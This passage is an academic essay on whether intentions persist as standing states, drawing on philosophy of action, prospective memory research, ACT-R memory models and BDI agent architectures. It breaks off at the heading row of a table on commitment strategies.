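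McDowell thinks that the intention in an action is the acting itself, under a description that brings out its psychological side, and not a separate thing that causes the action. An intention for the future is "a potential action biding its time", and it becomes the action as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. He warns against thinking of intentions as self-standing items.

But a caterpillar exists in its own right, and one that a bird eats before it becomes a butterfly was still a real animal. If a bus kills Ana before she has written a word, she did intend to finish, but there was never any writing for her intention to be an aspect of. McDowell can say that her intention was an action in waiting, whose nature is to become an action in progress at the right time unless the agent changes her mind, loses track of time or meets an obstacle. That description includes a trigger, a manifestation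 and a list of things that can interfere, which makes an action in waiting look very much like a disposition. On this view Ana has her intention while she sleeps, but the word "potential" still implies dispositions.

Brozzo and McDowell both count one intention where others count two. Marcus, in *Why There Are No Token States*, doubts that anyone can count states this way. Someone who crosses Columbus Avenue twice has made two crossings, each a particular event. With a state, we naturally ask how long it lasted. If we ask how many times some jelly has been liquid, we end up counting the times it melted, which are events. Marcus thinks the same is true of beliefs, desires and similar attitudes. If he is right, it makes no sense to ask whether Ana's intention at night is numerically the same as the one she acts on in the morning. We can ask only whether she intended throughout to finish, which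 is all the persistence claim requires.

### Intentions as early stages of actions

McDowell acknowledges a large debt to Michael Thompson, whose *Life and Action* (2008) starts from the way people explain what they are doing. A cook may say that she is breaking eggs because she is making an omelette, or because she intends to make one. Thompson treats these as the same kind of explanation. He holds that someone who intends to do something is already on the way to having done it.

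This account handles sleep better than one might expect, because actions in progress can have gaps. A builder who goes home for the night is still building a house, and Ana is still doing a doctorate at three in the morning. But an interrupted project has to differ in some way from an abandoned one. Two half-built houses may look alike on a Sunday, although one builder will be back on Monday and the other has given up. The obvious difference is in what the builders are disposed to do. Thompson could reply that the first builder is disposed to come back because she is building a house, and not the other way round, but the disposition would still be part of what distinguishes the two projects.

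Russell (2021), in *The Myth of a State of Intending*, turns the idea into a definition. An intention to bake bread is an intentional baking of bread that currently consists of some preparatory step, such as buying flour. Once the baker is kneading dough, she is no longer merely intending to bake. The intention is an early stage of the action, as a tadpole is an early stage of a frog. Russell uses this to explain the regularities that Bratman described. A man who intends to order dinner is likely to be thinking about restaurants, because that is one way to prepare an order. Similarly, a woman who intends to swim puts her book away because that is one way to prepare to swim. Agents take these steps by using their knowledge of how to do one thing by doing another, so no inner state has to cause them.

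Russell also argues, following Ferrero, that forming an intention is not a way of manipulating oneself. Isabella wants to nap at noon and expects to be too excited to remember, so in the morning she takes a slow-acting sleeping pill. If forming an intention meant setting up a state that would later cause her to lie down, it would seem to be the same kind of manipulation. But the pill will put Isabella to sleep even if she has changed her mind about the nap by noon, whereas an intention normally lapses when the agent changes her mind.

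Ana's first night is a harder test for Russell. Suppose she makes up her mind late one evening in March and falls asleep at once. She has not registered, read anything or told anyone. On Russell's definition, she intends to finish only if the action currently consists of some preparatory step, and she is not taking one. She has already finished deciding. Russell counts avoiding conflicts as preparation, but she is not avoiding anything while she sleeps. So she seems to have no intention until the next morning, when she looks up the registration form.

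Most people would say that Ana looks it up because she already intends to do the doctorate. Russell would say that she is exercising her knowledge of how to get a doctorate by registering for one. Her brother may know this equally well, but he is not looking up any forms. Russell describes such knowledge as a capacity and agrees that it is not itself an intention, since people know how to play basketball without intending to play. Russell leaves open what makes it true that someone is exercising the capacity. A defender of the dispositional view would answer that Ana, unlike her brother, has been disposed to use it since the previous evening.

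*Disjunctivism about Intending* rejects both the Bratman-style state and the view inspired by Thompson. It argues that someone who acts with the intention of baking bread is either baking bread intentionally or performing a failed version of that action, and that the two cases share no state of intention. This account does not obviously cover Ana's first night either, because she has not yet done anything that could succeed or fail.

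### Whether the intention adds anything to the project

Tenenbaum, in *Minimalism about Intention*, asks the narrower question of whether intentions for the future bring any rational requirements of their own. He treats projects as ordinary actions that take a long time, so once Ana has started, she faces the same requirements as anyone in the middle of doing something. Before she starts, her judgement about what she ought to do may be enough to explain what is required of her. If she judges that she should be in Paris in November, and can get there only by buying a ticket in October, she ought to buy the ticket, and forming an intention to go adds no further requirement.

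Tenenbaum then looks for a case in which the intention would have to add something. He imagines wanting a holiday in December, finding several cities equally attractive, and settling on Paris. He waits a few days for his pay before buying the ticket. During those days he has taken no step towards Paris, and his judgement does not favour it over the other cities. If he switched to another city for no reason, he would violate a requirement to stick to one's intentions, but Tenenbaum argues that there is no good reason to believe such a requirement exists. At most, he allows a requirement not to keep reopening questions, which would rest on people's limited time and information, not on the nature of intention. He is sceptical about that requirement as well.

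A single switch before buying the ticket does seem harmless. Brunero raises a different objection to Tenenbaum's later work in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*. He argues that someone can be irrational about the means to an intended end before doing anything towards it. Suppose that on her first night Ana knew that registration closed in the morning, and still did not intend to register. Tenenbaum could explain her irrationality by appeal to her judgement that she ought to do the doctorate. He could not give this explanation if she had merely picked the doctorate from several equally good options.

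None of this implies that she loses the intention while she sleeps. Tenenbaum compares intending with supposing. Supposing matters a great deal to how people form beliefs, but it arguably creates no special requirements on belief. His minimalism could be true whether intentions are dispositions or stored goals.

### Intending as believing

Other philosophers accept that Ana is in a mental state but deny that it is a distinctive one. In 2018 Berislav Marušić and John Schwenkler argued that to intend to do something is to believe, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. Ana's brother also believes that she will finish, but his belief rests on evidence about her, so it is not an intention.

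Schwenkler, in *Intention as Belief*, summarises the case for treating intention as belief with the example of a conference in February. A speaker who wonders whether he will go thinks about the reasons for and against going, not about how often he has kept such plans before. The same reasoning leads him both to intend to go and to believe that he will, and "I'm going to be there" expresses both attitudes. He also books a hotel in the conference city, which makes sense only if he believes that he will be there. A single state that is both intention and belief would explain all of this neatly, though Schwenkler admits that a better explanation could displace this one.

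On this view, while Ana is asleep she intends to finish in the same sense in which she believes that Lisbon is in Portugal. But philosophers disagree about standing beliefs just as they do about standing intentions. Schwitzgebel would say her belief consists in dispositions, and his opponents would say it is a stored representation.

Philip Clark has objected that people can believe they will do something without intending to do it. A woman tells herself, for good reasons, that she is going to break off an affair. When the moment comes, she is not moved to do it, and perhaps she never was going to. Clark concludes that she believed she would end it but did not intend to. He identifies the intention with a tendency, which he calls "being going to do" the thing. This tendency requires a belief but is distinct from it.

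Schwenkler replies that the woman's belief was weak, since she would not have bought expensive tickets for a weekend away with her lover if she had strongly believed that the affair was about to end. This reply is plausible, but it makes the strength of a practical belief depend on what the believer would do when something is at stake. Not buying the tickets is just like Ana's refusing a job that would leave no time for her thesis. So the belief must involve many of the dispositions that the multi-track account assigned to the intention.

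Schwenkler's argument against Clark's appeal to tendencies is weaker against an appeal to dispositions. A driver decides to go to the beach, not knowing that the only bridge has long been closed. He intends to go, yet someone who knows about the bridge cannot truthfully say that he is going to. So intending does not require being on course to succeed. But the driver can be disposed to go to the beach even though the closed bridge will stop him.

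### Intending as wanting

Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, gives conditions that are enough for someone to intend that something happen:

1. She desires it.
2. She believes that a certain situation will arise, and that behaving in a certain way in that situation would make the desired thing more likely.
3. If she believed that the situation had arisen, the desire and the belief would cause her to start behaving in that way, without further practical reasoning.

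Sinhababu holds that the intention is the desire itself, and that the other conditions are the background it needs. He offers this as an account of human psychology, and allows that people could build artificial intelligences whose intentions were not made up of desires and beliefs.

Ana meets these conditions while she sleeps if she has a standing desire for the doctorate and the conditional in the third clause is true of her. That clause has the form of the simple analysis of a disposition, with a belief as the trigger and the start of an action as the manifestation. Sinhababu therefore reduces the intention to a desire together with a disposition to act.

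The third clause also shares a problem with the simple analysis. On the morning when Ana lay in bed, she believed it was time to get up but did not start to. Sinhababu says a desire too weak to cause action is not an intention. He therefore has to agree with Broome that she did not intend to get up, unless he requires only a disposition to start, which something could mask.

Bratman mainly objects to such accounts on the grounds that wanting something most does not settle whether to do it. Sinhababu replies that people seldom reconsider any of their attitudes without a prompt, so the stability of intentions needs no special explanation. He also gives an example of an unstable intention. Susie intends to leave Robert tonight and knows exactly how he will plead with her, but when she is face to face with him, she changes her mind without having learned anything new. On Sinhababu's account,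 vivid sights and sounds strengthen a desire, so an intention is only as stable as the desire it consists of.

This is convincing about Susie. It is less convincing about Ana's choice of canals over lighthouses, because she found no reason to prefer either, and a difference in desire may not be what keeps her to canals. Sinhababu can also appeal to his claim that people avoid conflicting plans because they have beliefs about what they will do. Ana believes she will be writing about canals, so she makes no plans for lighthouses. But then her belief, not her desire, does what Bratman thought only an intention could do, and that belief must also last through the night.

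### Intention as working memory

Wu's view that intention is practical memory differs from all of these because it draws on the psychology of working memory, the system that holds and updates information during a task. "Intention isn't some static state", Wu writes. When Ana goes to the noticeboard intending to take one of the paper strips and sees one still attached, she comes to intend to take that one. Wu regards this as a small piece of practical reasoning that depends on a change in what working memory holds. In a review of Wu's *Movements of the Mind*, Shepherd explains that, on this view, an intention is a form of activity, not a state or an event. It consists in keeping hold of information, directing attention, and balancing concentration against openness to other things.

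Wu draws partly on experiments in which people heard different words in each ear and repeated the words from one ear. Those with a high working memory capacity noticed their own name in the other ear much less often than those with a low capacity. When experimenters told people to listen for their name as well, the high-capacity group noticed it much more often than the low-capacity group. Wu infers that people with the same intention can differ in how actively they hold it. Shepherd is not convinced, because people given the same instructions may still form slightly different intentions, and differences in motivation or skill could also produce the results. He also doubts that research on working memory describes anything unified enough for intention to depend on it so closely.

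The experiments concern intentions that people are carrying out, and Wu, in *Prècis of Movements of the Mind*, presents the theory as one of intention in action. The theory does not have to cover every intention. If it did, Ana would lose her intention to finish her doctorate whenever she slept, because she would not then be holding the doctorate in working memory for use. If a plan enters working memory only when someone carries it out, as Miller, Pribram and Galanter suggested, it must be somewhere else before that. Wu's account leaves open whether Ana keeps a record of her goal, a tendency to bring it to mind at the right time, or both.

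## How people keep delayed intentions in memory

Something has to preserve Ana's intention between the day she forms it and the days she acts on it. Psychologists study this preservation in delayed intentions, which people form now and carry out later. They call remembering such an intention in time to act on it "prospective memory", and they run experiments to find out whether the intention stays active during the delay or becomes inactive until something reactivates it.

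### Quicker recognition of things still to be done

In *Representation of Intentions*, Goschke and Kuhl (1993) had people memorise two short scripts, such as the steps for setting a table and for clearing a desk, then told them which one they would have to carry out later. On a recognition test given before they carried it out, people recognised words from that script faster than words from the other one. This difference, called the intention-superiority effect, did not appear when people expected only to watch someone else carry out the script. Goschke and Kuhl concluded that intentions have heightened activation in long-term memory, below the threshold for coming to mind.

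Activation is a number attached to an item in memory that sets how readily the item comes to mind or guides behaviour. Nobody observed it directly in these experiments, and a simpler explanation of the reaction times is that people rehearsed the script they were about to carry out. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, point out that the message saying which script to carry out stayed on the screen for two seconds before the test. That is long enough to repeat "spread the table cloth" at least once, and people who will soon have to perform the steps from memory have good reason to do so. Goschke and Kuhl had tried to rule out rehearsal, and the effect persisted even when people expected a final memory test on both scripts, but it is hard to be sure that nobody rehearsed during those two seconds.

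The advantage also comes and goes. In one of the original experiments, people had to stop the recognition test when they thought fifteen minutes had passed. They were faster on the words from their own script at the beginning and just before they stopped, but not in the middle.

Other psychologists later tested whether the advantage depends on how soon people expect to act. They had 48 students memorise the steps for brewing coffee and for making a sandwich, then take the recognition test about a minute after learning which list they would use. Half of the students expected to use that list straight after the test. They recognised its words in 889 milliseconds on average, compared with 1,012 for the other list. The other half expected one more short task in between, and averaged 1,008 milliseconds for the list they would use and 1,001 for the other. Expecting one extra task was enough to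 remove the advantage, which is difficult to explain if intentions stay more active than other memories until people carry them out.

The advantage may even be a by-product of looking out for the moment to act. Gilbert, Hadjipavlou and Raoelison (2013), in *Automaticity and Control in Prospective Memory*, built a computer simulation of someone who does one task while intending to respond to a particular cue. The simulation responded faster to intended items, by 7.5 per cent of its average response time on standard settings and by 18.2 per cent when it monitored heavily for the cue. With no monitoring, it responded slightly more slowly to them. People may not work the same way, but the result is a reason not to treat the advantage as a direct measure of how an intention is stored.

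### After the task is done

Richard Marsh and his co-workers tested what happens to the advantage once people have carried out the script. They had people decide as quickly as possible whether a string of letters was a word. After performing a script, people responded more slowly to its words than to words from a script they had only memorised. Möschl, Fischer and colleagues include these 1998 results in their review of 36 studies, *Aftereffects and Deactivation of Completed Prospective Memory Intentions* (2020). Marsh, Hicks and Bryan (1999), in *The Activation of Unrelated and Canceled Intentions*, found the same reversal when they cancelled the task. Meilan, in *Activation and Deactivation Processes in the Postponed Intention Paradigm*, repeated Goschke and Kuhl's procedure and found an advantage before people acted but none afterwards.

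Given the result for cancelled tasks, the effect seems to depend on having the intention and not just on how well people have learned the script. People still remember the steps of a cancelled task, but they no longer intend to carry them out.

However, experiments that bring back the old cue suggest that an intention can persist after its task is over. Suppose a woman has to press a key whenever a certain word appears. The experimenter tells her that this task is over, but later the word appears again. *The failure of deactivating intentions* (Walser, Fischer and Goschke, 2012) reports four experiments in which old cues slowed people down more than equally unusual items that had never been cues, although the effect faded with time. In some other experiments, people pressed the key again by mistake, much as someone might take the same pill twice.

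Möschl and colleagues think both groups of findings may be right, because circumstances affect how quickly an intention stops affecting behavior. For example, mistakes are more likely when the cue is striking and strongly linked to the action. Most of the studies had only 9 to 40 people per condition or study, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

The mistaken key presses are a problem for the single-track account, on which an intention is just a tendency to act when the time comes. The woman no longer intends to press the key, but she may still tend to press it when she sees the word. (Some researchers suggest that the old cue leads people to form the intention again by mistake, in which case she would intend to press it after all.) Defenders of the multi-track account can say that she has lost most of the relevant dispositions. If asked, she would not say she was going to press the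 key, and she would not mind if it were taken away.

### Watching for the cue or being reminded by it

Gilles Einstein and Mark McDaniel published one of the first laboratory studies of prospective memory in 1990. Trafton and Harrison (2023), in *A memory for goals model of prospective memory*, describe the study's second experiment. Twenty-four young adults and 24 older ones memorised 42 short lists of words, and had to press a key whenever a particular word turned up, which happened three times. The young adults remembered to press the key 28 per cent of the time when the word was familiar ("rake") and 83 per cent of the time when it was unfamiliar ("sone"). The figures for the older adults were 36 and 94 per cent.

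Everyone had the same simple intention, so most of the difference came from the cue. One explanation is that an unusual word is easier to notice for someone who is already looking out for it. Another is that "sone" brings the intention to mind by itself, because it has few other associations.

Einstein and McDaniel's multiprocess theory allows for both monitoring and spontaneous retrieval. *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control* (2025) illustrates the difference with buying groceries. A person who is monitoring keeps the errand in mind and scans the street for a shop. In spontaneous retrieval, she is thinking about something else when the sight of a shop reminds her. *Differential contributions of working memory and inhibitory control to prospective memory* (2026) contrasts this theory with a rival, which holds that to succeed, people must always set aside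 some attention to prepare for the cue.

The main evidence for monitoring is that it interferes with other work. In *Exploring anterior thalamus functional connectivity with cortical regions in prospective memory* (2025), people became slower and less accurate at a demanding memory task when they also had to respond to an occasional cue. People can reduce this interference by monitoring more where cues are likely and less elsewhere. An influential 2003 paper by Melissa Guynn divides monitoring into a general readiness to treat things as cues and the checking for them. Valdez and Bugg (2026) point out in *Is Prospective Memory Monitoring Governed by Dual Processes* that nobody had replicated Guynn's findings before their own attempt.

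The mistaken key presses are good evidence for spontaneous retrieval, because people who believe a task is over have no reason to look out for its cue. Möschl and colleagues also report that old cues had effects even when people were probably not monitoring for them. But spontaneous retrieval still takes some attention. In experiments that encouraged people to rely on it, a moderately demanding second task did not disrupt it, but having to produce random numbers did.

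Ana can monitor for ten minutes while she waits for a bus, but she cannot spend four years constantly looking for opportunities to finish her doctorate. If the multiprocess theory is right, she must rely largely on reminders, such as the poster about the visiting speaker.

### How often people think about what they intend

According to an old idea, unfinished tasks keep intruding on people's thoughts until they finish them. In 1927 Bluma Zeigarnik reported that people remembered interrupted tasks better than completed ones, but Altmann and Trafton note that others have had trouble replicating this. In *Consider it done!*, Masicampo and Baumeister (2011) found that unfulfilled goals caused intrusive thoughts while people were reading something unrelated, and kept words related to the goals easily accessible. Making a plan to reach the goal could remove these effects. There seems to be no published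 direct replication, so this finding calls for some caution.

If it is right, an intention can remain in place while the signs of its activity disappear, which matters for the persistence claim. People who have just made a plan have not reached their goal or given it up. If anything, they are more firmly settled on pursuing it.

Dupre and Ball (2026), in *Let it go*, looked at this more directly by asking 320 students what they were thinking about. The students had to press the space bar when certain words appeared in a later part of the experiment, and then type the word that went with each one. Until then, they judged whether strings of letters were words. Four times during this delay, they reported whether they were thinking about the letter strings, the delayed intention or something else.

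Each student did this twice. The first time, students who expected reminders thought about the intention about as often as those who did not. By the second time, the students who expected reminders had seen them work. Students without reminders reported thinking about the intention at 45 per cent of the probes in one group and 36 per cent in another, compared with 16 and 13 per cent for students told that reminders were certain to appear. Students told there was an even chance of reminders came in between.

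The students who trusted the reminders had not given up the task, since they responded correctly 76 per cent of the time when the reminders appeared. When the reminders unexpectedly failed to appear, their accuracy was only 15 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for students who had never expected any. Dupre and Ball call the evidence for this difference between the groups equivocal. The difference may mean that trusting a reminder leads people to store less of the intention themselves, as Ana may have done with the dentist appointment in her calendar. They might remember only that a reminder will show them what to do. Dupre and Ball speculate that this simpler goal persists in an "activity-silent" state and can be reactivated when the reminder appears.

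### If-then plans

Some people also remind themselves by choosing a cue in advance. Ana might resolve that if she has finished breakfast, she will open chapter three, rather than resolving only to write more. Psychologists call this an implementation intention, or an if-then plan. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, combined 94 tests and found that such plans improved goal achievement by 0.65 standard deviations on average, a medium-to-large effect. A newer meta-analysis of 642 tests found effects between 0.27 and 0.66 across measures of thought, feeling and behaviour. The effects were larger when the plans had an if-then form, when people rehearsed them and when people were highly motivated to reach the goal.

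An if-then plan specifies a trigger and a manifestation, so forming one seems to be a way to give oneself a disposition. Researchers have tested whether such plans make the trigger easier to notice. *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* (2015) describes experiments that measure how quickly people recognise words for the planned situation, on the assumption that quicker responses mean the situation is more accessible in memory.

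The role of motivation suggests that Ana's intention is more than the link between breakfast and chapter three. If she stopped caring about the doctorate, the link might survive for a while, but it would probably have less effect on what she does. Her intention can already guide her actions in many ways, and the plan adds a reliable one.

### Looking for intentions in the brain

Brain scans could in principle show whether an intention stays active when it has no visible effect on behaviour. *The Future Orientation of Past Memory* (Underwood, Guynn and Cohen, 2015) describes a study of Brodmann area 10, a region at the very front of the brain. In trials without a cue, this area was more active once people had been told to expect one. This suggests that something was going on during the delay, but it does not show what the people intended to do.

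Since Sam Gilbert's work in 2011, researchers have also tried to decode the content of delayed intentions from brain scans. They train a program on scans from people with different intentions, then test whether it can identify someone's intention from other scans. *Cognitive Flexibility Improves Memory for Delayed Intentions* (2019) did this with 28 people who were doing one task while waiting for a particular face or scene. The program distinguished face trials from scene trials well above chance. Its evidence for the intended category weakened as the other task became harder, although difficulty accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation. People may hold an intention less actively when they are busy, without dropping it.

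An intention for later may also differ from an intention for now in more than strength. In *Current and future goals are represented in opposite patterns in object-selective cortex*, van Loon and colleagues (2018) asked 24 people to remember a type of object, such as a cow or a skate, that they would have to find in either the first or the second of two searches. A brain region that represents types of object showed opposite patterns of activity for objects needed now and objects needed later. In *Separating the present and the future*, Yu and Postle (2018) take this to mean that the brain stores the two kinds of information in different ways.

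All of these delays are short. For example, Caccialupi, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Parametric Grip‐Force Anticipation From fMRI Data*, studied how the brain represents an intended grip strength over a nine-second delay. Gilbert (2015), in *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment*, mentions that some psychologists distinguish "vigilance", where a person may consciously rehearse an intention for a short time, from prospective memory proper, where the intention leaves consciousness and has to come back. A person can rehearse an intention continuously for nine seconds. Most of the behavioural experiments last only minutes, so they are also poor evidence about an intention that lasts four years.

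### A formula for forgetting and remembering goals

A mathematical model can at least show what would happen over longer periods if the same principles held. Altmann and Trafton based their model on ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking that John Anderson and others developed. Earlier versions of ACT-R had a special store that kept unfinished goals perfectly in order. Altmann and Trafton left out this store and treated goals like other memories, which fade unless people use them.

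In ACT-R, an item's base-level activation, B, depends on how long ago each past use of it was. Brasoveanu (2015), in *Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory*, gives the standard equation, in which t₁ is the time since one use, t₂ the time since another, and so on:

B = ln(t₁^−0.5 + t₂^−0.5 + ... + tₙ^−0.5)

Recent uses add more than old ones, and frequent use adds up. Anything a person is attending to can add further activation if it has a link to the item. The total activation, A, is B plus this contribution from cues. Since activation also fluctuates at random, the equation for retrieval gives a probability:

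P = 1 / (1 + e^((threshold − A)/s))

Here s is the amount of random fluctuation, and 0.4 is a typical value. The threshold varies between models and is 0 in the following example.

Suppose Ana means to return two library books, and thought about doing so one, four and nine hours ago. The three thoughts contribute 1, 1/2 and 1/3, which add up to about 1.83, so B is the natural logarithm of 1.83, or about 0.61. If she doesn't think about the books for the next 100 hours, B falls to about −1.23. The table shows how likely she is to remember them with and without a cue.

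| Ana's situation | B | Added by the cue | Chance of retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| She thought of the books 1, 4 and 9 hours ago | 0.61 | 0 | 82% |
| 100 hours later, with no cue | −1.23 | 0 | 4% |
| 100 hours later, she sees the library's returns slot | −1.23 | 2.0 | 87% |
| 100 hours later, she sees her bag, which has links to five things | −1.23 | 0.39 | 11% |

The last two rows follow from ACT-R's rule that a cue weakens as it gains links. Its strength is usually 2 minus the natural logarithm of its number of links. The returns slot is linked only to returning the books, so it adds the full 2.0. Trafton and Harrison use the same idea to explain Einstein and McDaniel's results. In their model, common words like "rake" have many links and rare words like "sone" are linked only to the intention, so the rare word is a better reminder.

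The numbers are only illustrative. Measuring time in seconds would lower every value of B by the same amount, and the threshold would have to be lowered to match, but the pattern would stay the same. If Ana never thought about the books again for a year, she would have only about a 3 per cent chance of remembering them, even at the returns slot. The doctorate is different because she keeps thinking about it. If she had thought about it once a day for a year, B would be about 2.0 and the chance of retrieval over 99 per cent. After a month's holiday without thinking about it, the chance would still be about 99 per cent.

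Nobody has tested the model on intentions of this length. Altmann and Trafton tested it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move discs between pegs and have to set goals aside while they deal with smaller ones. New goals arose about every seven seconds. The model implied that people should spend one or two seconds fixing each goal in memory. They took 2.4 seconds per goal to plan, which fits because they also needed time to work out the next goal. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people during a similar puzzle and found that the longer a goal had been suspended, the longer people took to return to it. This is consistent with goals fading over time, though more complex interruptions also slowed people down.

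### Why a stored goal behaves like a disposition

In the second row of the table, the goal of returning the books has almost no effect, but it would probably come to mind if Ana saw the returns slot, just as a glass in a cupboard would probably break if someone struck it. The cue is the disposition's trigger, retrieval is its manifestation, and the stored item with its history of use is its basis. Like fragility, the disposition comes in degrees, and it can weaken without any particular event removing it.

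The model also has something like a mask. Altmann and Trafton assume that the most active goal guides behaviour, so a newer goal can keep an older one from coming to mind. They say that someone who wonders what she was doing has to find the right cue, which can be a thought as well as a thing. In the case of Al and the corkscrew, putting away the broom plausibly left other goals more active until something he saw or thought of reminded him. If so, his goal was in memory all along, which supports Mele's view that Al had a single lasting intention.

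But the same equations apply to Ana's memory that Lisbon is in Portugal. Ordinary facts also tend to come to mind in response to a cue, so this tendency cannot be what makes something an intention. In Trafton and Harrison's model, the stored item specifies a cue and an action, and the program has rules for using it. After retrieving the item, the program checks that the cue is on the screen, carries out the action and returns to its earlier task. Without those rules, the program would not act on the item.

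The model supports the persistence claim, because the stored item, the rules and the resulting dispositions all remain between uses. It does not settle the constitution claim, since both sides can accept the stored item and the rules.

### Whether a waiting intention is occurrent

If occurrent states are conscious states, Dupre and Ball's probes come close to measuring whether an intention is occurrent. On this account, the intention was standing at more than half of the probes, even among the students without reminders. The probes are less informative on the other accounts, because an intention can have effects while a person is thinking about something else.

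On the engagement account, the best evidence of whether an intention is occurrent is whether it slows other work. If looking out for a cue slows someone down, her intention is probably interacting with other processes, and so is occurrent even when it is not conscious. If she relies on the cue to remind her and works as fast as usual, her intention is probably standing until the cue appears. Goschke and Kuhl's results are harder to interpret, because their test showed people words from the script. The intention may have been standing until the word "cloth" appeared on the screen and engaged it.

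Activation in ACT-R is different from what Bartlett means by internal activity. B falls between uses because the earlier uses recede into the past, and a high B means only that the item would be easy to retrieve. Ana's intention to get a doctorate could have a high B all through a dreamless night without the intention itself being active. Brain scans are better evidence about Bartlett's kind of activity, and they suggest that some intentions are active over delays of a few seconds. They could not easily show that an intention was inactive, since a scanner may miss weak or spread-out activity.

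The manifestation account fits spontaneous retrieval well, since seeing the returns slot produces an occurrent thought of the books. It fits monitoring less well. If Ana reads more slowly because she spends ten minutes watching for her bus stop, the account still counts her intention to get off there as standing, even though it is affecting almost everything she does.

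## Programs that store goals as explicit data

In a BDI program, which has separate data structures for beliefs, desires and intentions, a waiting intention is usually an entry in a list that a programmer can print out. Psychologists have to infer what happens to a person's waiting intention from reaction times and brain scans. If the entry is the intention, the persistence claim is true of these programs by design, because the entry stays in the list while the program does other things. But an entry has no effect unless another part of the program reads it, so perhaps the intention is the entry together with the part that reads it.

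Programmers say that a program "believes" whatever is in its belief store and "wants" whatever is in its goal store. These are technical uses of the words, and they leave open whether programs have minds.

### A design for an agent with limited time

In 1988 Bratman and colleagues turned the planning theory into a design for an artificial agent. Besides beliefs and desires, the agent has a library of recipes for getting things done and a separate store for the plans it has adopted. A means-end reasoner proposes ways to fill the gaps in those plans, and an opportunity analyser proposes options when the world changes. A filter screens these proposals, and a deliberation process weighs the ones that pass and adds the one it chooses to the agent's intentions.

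The filter has two parts, which run in parallel. The compatibility filter removes options that conflict with existing plans. It has to be much quicker than deliberation, or it would save no time, so it might check only whether two activities overlap in time and place. Such a rough check will sometimes let through an option that conflicts with the agent's plans, or block one that does not. The override is a set of conditions under which the agent deliberates about an incompatible option anyway. The agent then reconsiders the conflicting intention, though it may decide to keep it.

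Bratman and colleagues illustrate the override with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie has to fix a faulty screen before going on to other jobs, and brings a new picture tube on the assumption that the old one has burnt out. On arrival, Rosie finds that someone has turned the contrast down. Reconsidering the plan is worthwhile because it saves an expensive part. In a second case, the old tube has failed but Rosie could repair it. Rosie compares repair with replacement and chooses repair, which is slightly better, but the comparison takes so long that it would have been better to install the new tube right away.

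An agent is "cautious" when it reconsiders in such cases and "bold" when it does not. No setting of the override is right every time, since a more sensitive one wastes more time and a less sensitive one misses more good options. Bratman and colleagues point out that if an override triggered deliberation only when it would lead to a worthwhile change of plan, the agent would have no need to deliberate, because it could simply switch to the new option whenever the override went off.

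### One turn of the cycle

Programs in this tradition repeat a cycle of steps. Here is one turn of it, for an imaginary program with Ana's goals.

1. Update beliefs. An email announces that the archive will close in March, and the program adds this to its beliefs.
2. Generate options. The program could order copies of the papers or visit another archive. A second email offers a place on a boat for a year.
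3. Filter. The boat conflicts with finishing the doctorate and triggers no override, so the program discards it.
4. Adopt an intention. The program compares the two ways of seeing the papers and adds "order copies" to its intentions.
5. Expand the plan. The library's recipe for ordering copies has three steps, which are to fill in a form, pay and wait.
6. Act. The program fills in the form.
7. Reconsider. It checks whether it should now drop any of its goals, and starts again.

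The order varies between systems. Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, describe a well-known version by Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff that carries out one step of one intention, takes in whatever has happened, and then updates its goals and intentions. Most of these programs take their plans from a library a programmer has written. Each rule in the library consists of an event to respond to, a condition on the program's beliefs, and a series of steps. If a plan fails, the program looks for another rule for the same event. It chooses a plan for each subgoal only when it reaches that subgoal, so its plans are partial in Bratman's sense.

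According to *Planning Agents*, the first working system of this kind was the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS). Georgeff and Lansky (1987), in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, used it to control a mobile robot. They represented the robot's beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly so that the program could reason about and change them. Rao and Georgeff (1995) recommended the approach for systems such as air traffic control, which had proved very difficult and expensive to build with ordinary software techniques.

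### When to give up a goal

The last step of the cycle needs a rule about when to drop a goal. In 1990 Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, built such a rule into their definition of intention. They start by defining a persistent goal. An agent x has p as a persistent goal if:

1. x wants p to be true later;
2. x believes that p is not true now;
3. x will not stop wanting p to be true later before coming to believe either that p is true or that p will never be true.

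In symbols, with minor changes to their notation:

P-GOAL(x, p) = GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p))

LATER p means that p is false now but true at some future time, and □¬p means that p is false from now on. BEFORE(a, b) means that if b ever comes true, a comes true first. Roughly, an agent intends an action when it has the persistent goal of believing it is about to do the action and then doing it. The belief requirement rules out cases in which the agent accidentally does what it wanted to do.

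The third clause makes having a persistent goal depend on what happens later. Suppose a head injury in Ana's third year wipes out her goal. She has stopped wanting the degree without first believing that she had it or could never get it. The definition therefore implies that she never had the persistent goal, even in her first year when she was turning down boats. A better definition would require only that she be disposed to keep the goal, since an accident can remove a disposition that she really had. The problem matters less to programmers, who can use the definition as a specification and treat losing a goal this way as a bug.

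Rao and Georgeff's logic represents the same states of mind as sets of possible futures. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) gives the example of Phil, a member of the House of Representatives who could stand again, run for the Senate or retire. He knows that he could retire but does not want to, so some of the futures he believes possible include retirement, but none of those he has as goals do. Deliberation narrows his goal futures to those in which he follows his best plan, and these represent his intentions. Neither logic specifies how a machine should store an intention. A programmer could satisfy Cohen and Levesque's definition with a list of goals or with something quite different, as long as the program kept and dropped its goals at the right times.

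*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) also compares agents with different degrees of commitment. In Sardina and Padgham's summary, a blindly committed agent drops a goal only when it believes it has achieved the goal. A single-minded agent also drops a goal it believes impossible, which makes its goals persistent in Cohen and Levesque's sense. An open-minded agent even drops a goal it could still achieve, if its reason for having the goal no longer holds.

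If the university cuts Ana's funding in her second year, what she does about the doctorate will depend on her strategy and on what else she believes at that point.

| Ana's beliefs after the cut | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
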